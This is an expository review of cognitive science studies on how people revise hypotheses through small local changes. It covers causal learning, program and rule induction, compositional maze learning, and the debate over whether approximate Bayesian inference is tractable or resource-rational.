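*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence that people revise their hypotheses through small changes. It analysed three experiments, with 370 people in total, on how people learn cause and effect. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time.

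Participants investigated devices with three or four components. In each test they could switch components on or off and see which others became active. They then drew arrows to show which components they thought affected which. There are 25 possible diagrams for three components, 543 for four and 29,281 for five, so keeping a probability for every diagram soon becomes impractical.

In Bramley and colleagues' model, a person holds only one diagram. After a test, the person picks a pair of components, reconsiders the arrow between them while assuming the rest of the diagram is right, and may repeat this a few times. If the diagram changes, the person forgets the evidence behind the change, but the new diagram retains some of that information and is the starting point for the next revision.

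Suppose an arrow makes its target active 80% of the time when its source is on, and components become active by themselves 10% of the time. A person who has drawn only an arrow from X to Y switches on X and sees both Y and Z become active. An arrow from X to Z would make Z's activity 82% likely, compared with 10% for no arrow or an arrow from Z to X. If the three options start out equally likely, the person adds the arrow from X to Z with probability of about 80%.

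If the diagram already contains an arrow from Y to Z, Z's activity is less surprising. Its probability is 82% without a direct arrow from X and 96% with one. An arrow from Z back to X would make a loop, which the rules forbid, so the person adds the direct arrow only about 54% of the time. The same evidence leads to different revisions depending on what the person already believes. This may be why participants often added an unnecessary direct arrow when the true device was a chain.

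Participants tended to change their diagrams only a little at a time. With four components, each new diagram differed from the last in an average of 1.7 of the six possible connections. A learner that sampled each new diagram from the exact Bayesian probabilities would have changed 2.9, and one that chose diagrams at random would have changed 4.0. When asked to predict a test's outcome, participants gave answers closer to what their current diagram implied than to an average over all diagrams' predictions. The fitted searches were typically only one or two revisions long.

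Two other simple methods explained much of the behaviour. One draws an arrow from whatever component the person switched on to everything that then becomes active. The other, proposed by Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), keeps a hypothesis until the data are surprising and then samples a new one from the exact probabilities. With this second method the learner has to reconsider less often but must remember all the evidence, and the method does not explain how the learner samples the new hypothesis.

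The local revision model fitted best overall, but it best described only 85 people. The method of Bonawitz and colleagues best described 102, and the arrow-drawing rule 80. Another 70 best fitted a version that made small changes but ignored the evidence. When Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed their local revision model, the analysis often misclassified them as ignoring the evidence. The results are therefore strong evidence that people rarely start again from scratch, but weaker evidence about how any one person chooses revisions.

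### Learning programs from examples

Causal diagrams with three or four components form a small set. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) applied the same kind of random search to a much larger set, all programs that can be built from a few basic operations, such as joining two strings, removing the first symbol, tossing a coin and calling another function. They wanted to know whether a learner needs inborn knowledge of grammar to learn a language from correct sentences alone.

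Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi had shown theoretically that an ideal learner can do without such knowledge. Like Solomonoff's predictor, that learner considers every computation. Yang and Piantadosi built a version that runs on a computer and tested it on 74 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a pattern. One contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where the a's are followed by an equal number of b's. A program for this language can combine two functions, one that prints some number of a's and another that adds a b for each. The model gives shorter programs higher prior probability.

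The model found the underlying pattern from a few examples in almost every case. Yang and Piantadosi made the search easier by giving programs partial credit. For example, a program that prints aaa gets some credit for the observed string aaab because its output is missing only the last symbol. Partial credit guides the search in a way that the password game does not.

An earlier draft with nearly the same title, Yang (2017), reports how much the program searched. It ran 12 chains of 50,000 steps each, 600,000 in all, and often needed only 5 to 10 strings to learn the right pattern. A person who considered one program a second would need about a week without sleep to consider as many. The result shows that a little data can be enough to identify a program, but not that people find the program this way. Yang and Piantadosi describe the model as an idealised learner to which others can add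 human limitations.

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Joshua Rule and colleagues (2024) present a model that searches for metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs, instead of searching for rules directly. For example, a metaprogram might store the examples as given, then put a variable in place of the parts that differ between them. A rule that takes many choices to write directly may take only a few such revisions, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

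On 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers, this model matched human learning more closely than the alternatives and needed orders of magnitude less search. It performed as well as the median person using an amount of computation consistent with conservative estimates of how long people think. This makes it a more plausible account of human learning than a search with hundreds of thousands of steps, though people may use different operations even if the amount of computation is similar.

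### Simple patterns and reusable parts

People can also save effort by reusing parts they already know, as DreamCoder does with its library. In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality* (2026), Rubino, Dayan and Wu studied this using mazes with one hidden correct path. Participants moved left, right or up, and lost a life for each wrong move. Each path arranged two of six possible four-move pieces in an abstract pattern, such as AABAB.

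Knowing the pieces greatly reduces the number of hypotheses. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 moves. But there are only 15 ways to choose two pieces from six, and 32 ways to fill five places with those two, so there are at most 480 paths of five pieces.

In the first experiment, 66 people chose correctly 74% of the time without a time limit and 69% with 20 seconds per maze. They made fewer errors in the middle of a piece than at the start of a new one, which suggests that they recognised the pieces. Time pressure reduced this difference but did not remove it.

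Participants also favoured simple orders. Rubino and colleagues measured simplicity by counting repeated and mirrored fragments of every length. After AABAB, for example, adding another A gives a score of 7 and adding B gives 6. This measure predicted accuracy better than several others, including the length of the shortest description in a small language for paths. Counting fragments is easy and avoids the search needed to find a shortest description.

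The preference for simple orders was just as strong under time pressure, and people generally responded faster when it applied. It also appeared in a second experiment that gave no instructions about the pieces, and in a third whose paths didn't contain them. In all three experiments, people preferred simplicity more than the structure of the mazes justified. This is good evidence of a general bias, which probably helps in environments with repeating patterns but can mislead people elsewhere.

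### Whether approximation makes the problem easier

Many psychologists accept that exact Bayesian inference is too hard for a brain and reply that people only approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this often does not help, because computer scientists have proved that many kinds of Bayesian inference are intractable even to approximate.

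For example, take a 3-SAT problem with 40 variables and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine sets the variables at random and rings a bell if all the conditions hold. If it lands tails, the machine rings the bell with probability 2^−80. Suppose the bell rings. If no assignment satisfies the conditions, the coin must have landed tails. If at least one does, the bell had a probability of at least 2^−40 of ringing after heads, so heads is at least a trillion times as likely as tails.

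Anyone who can estimate the probability of heads to within 0.4 can therefore tell whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution. An algorithm that made such estimates in polynomial time for problems of every size would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

Random search does no better here. If there is exactly one solution and a chain starts at tails, it will propose heads with the right assignment only about once in a trillion tries. Until then, every sample will be tails, so the estimated probability of tails will be 1. The proof that such chains eventually give the right probabilities provides no useful limit on how long they take.

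One reply is that people do not face arbitrary problems. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no events form a sequence in which each depends only on the one before. The events have 2^100 possible combinations, but a learner can calculate the probability of the last event with about 400 multiplications, by working through the sequence and keeping only the probabilities of yes and no for the current event. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) explains that exact inference is tractable when each variable has few possible values and the network of dependencies is close enough to a tree. Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable when exact inference is not.

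This reply is promising but incomplete until someone identifies the restrictions that everyday problems satisfy. If it is right, people should do much worse on problems without those restrictions, and this can be tested.

Another option is to drop the claim that people approximate the ideal. The objection is about the accuracy of the results, and Kwisthout and colleagues accept that brains may run algorithms of this kind. Changing one or two arrows in a diagram takes little computation, even if nothing guarantees that the result is close to the best diagram. The philosopher Arnon Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, goes further and calls it "simply mistaken" to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality. He allows that describing the brain as rational within its limits may be a sound research method.

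Researchers who drop the claim can no longer use Bayes' rule to explain why people's judgements are often good. They have to explain this separately for each method and type of problem.

### Whether such a search is worth the effort

Supporters of resource rationality, the view that people make nearly the best use of limited time and memory, argue that searching for hypotheses by small random changes and stopping early is often a good use of time. People could search this way even if it were not a good use of their time.

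Suppose the evidence gives one of two options a 70% chance of being right. The best strategy is to choose that option every time. A person who instead draws a single sample from these probabilities and follows it is right 58% of the time, and one who follows the majority of five independent samples is right 63% of the time. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and each sample takes a second.

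| Time needed to act on a decision | Points per minute with one sample | Points per minute with five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 1.1 |

It is better to stop after one sample when decisions are quick and to draw more when each decision takes longer. To show that people search efficiently, an experiment would therefore have to measure the costs and rewards, work out how much search is best, and compare that with what people do. Dasgupta and colleagues instead chose the number of steps that best fitted people's answers. They cite an earlier finding that people generate more hypotheses when they are more uncertain, which suggests that people adjust somewhat to the value of searching, but they leave open how people decide when to stop.

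Bramley and colleagues' data do not settle the question either. People who changed their diagrams less were more accurate, but careless participants make large random changes, which would produce the same correlation. The few people whose judgements best fitted exact Bayesian inference were among the most accurate, so a more thorough method could improve accuracy in these tasks, but nobody measured the extra effort it would take.

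Even a well-chosen amount of sampling may not be the best use of limited effort. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* points out that a simple rule ignoring Bayes' theorem can sometimes outperform approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. Davis argues that researchers should also ask how people choose their representation of a problem. In Rubino and colleagues' mazes, thinking in pieces instead of single moves cuts billions of possibilities to a few hundred, a far larger reduction than any change in when to stop sampling.
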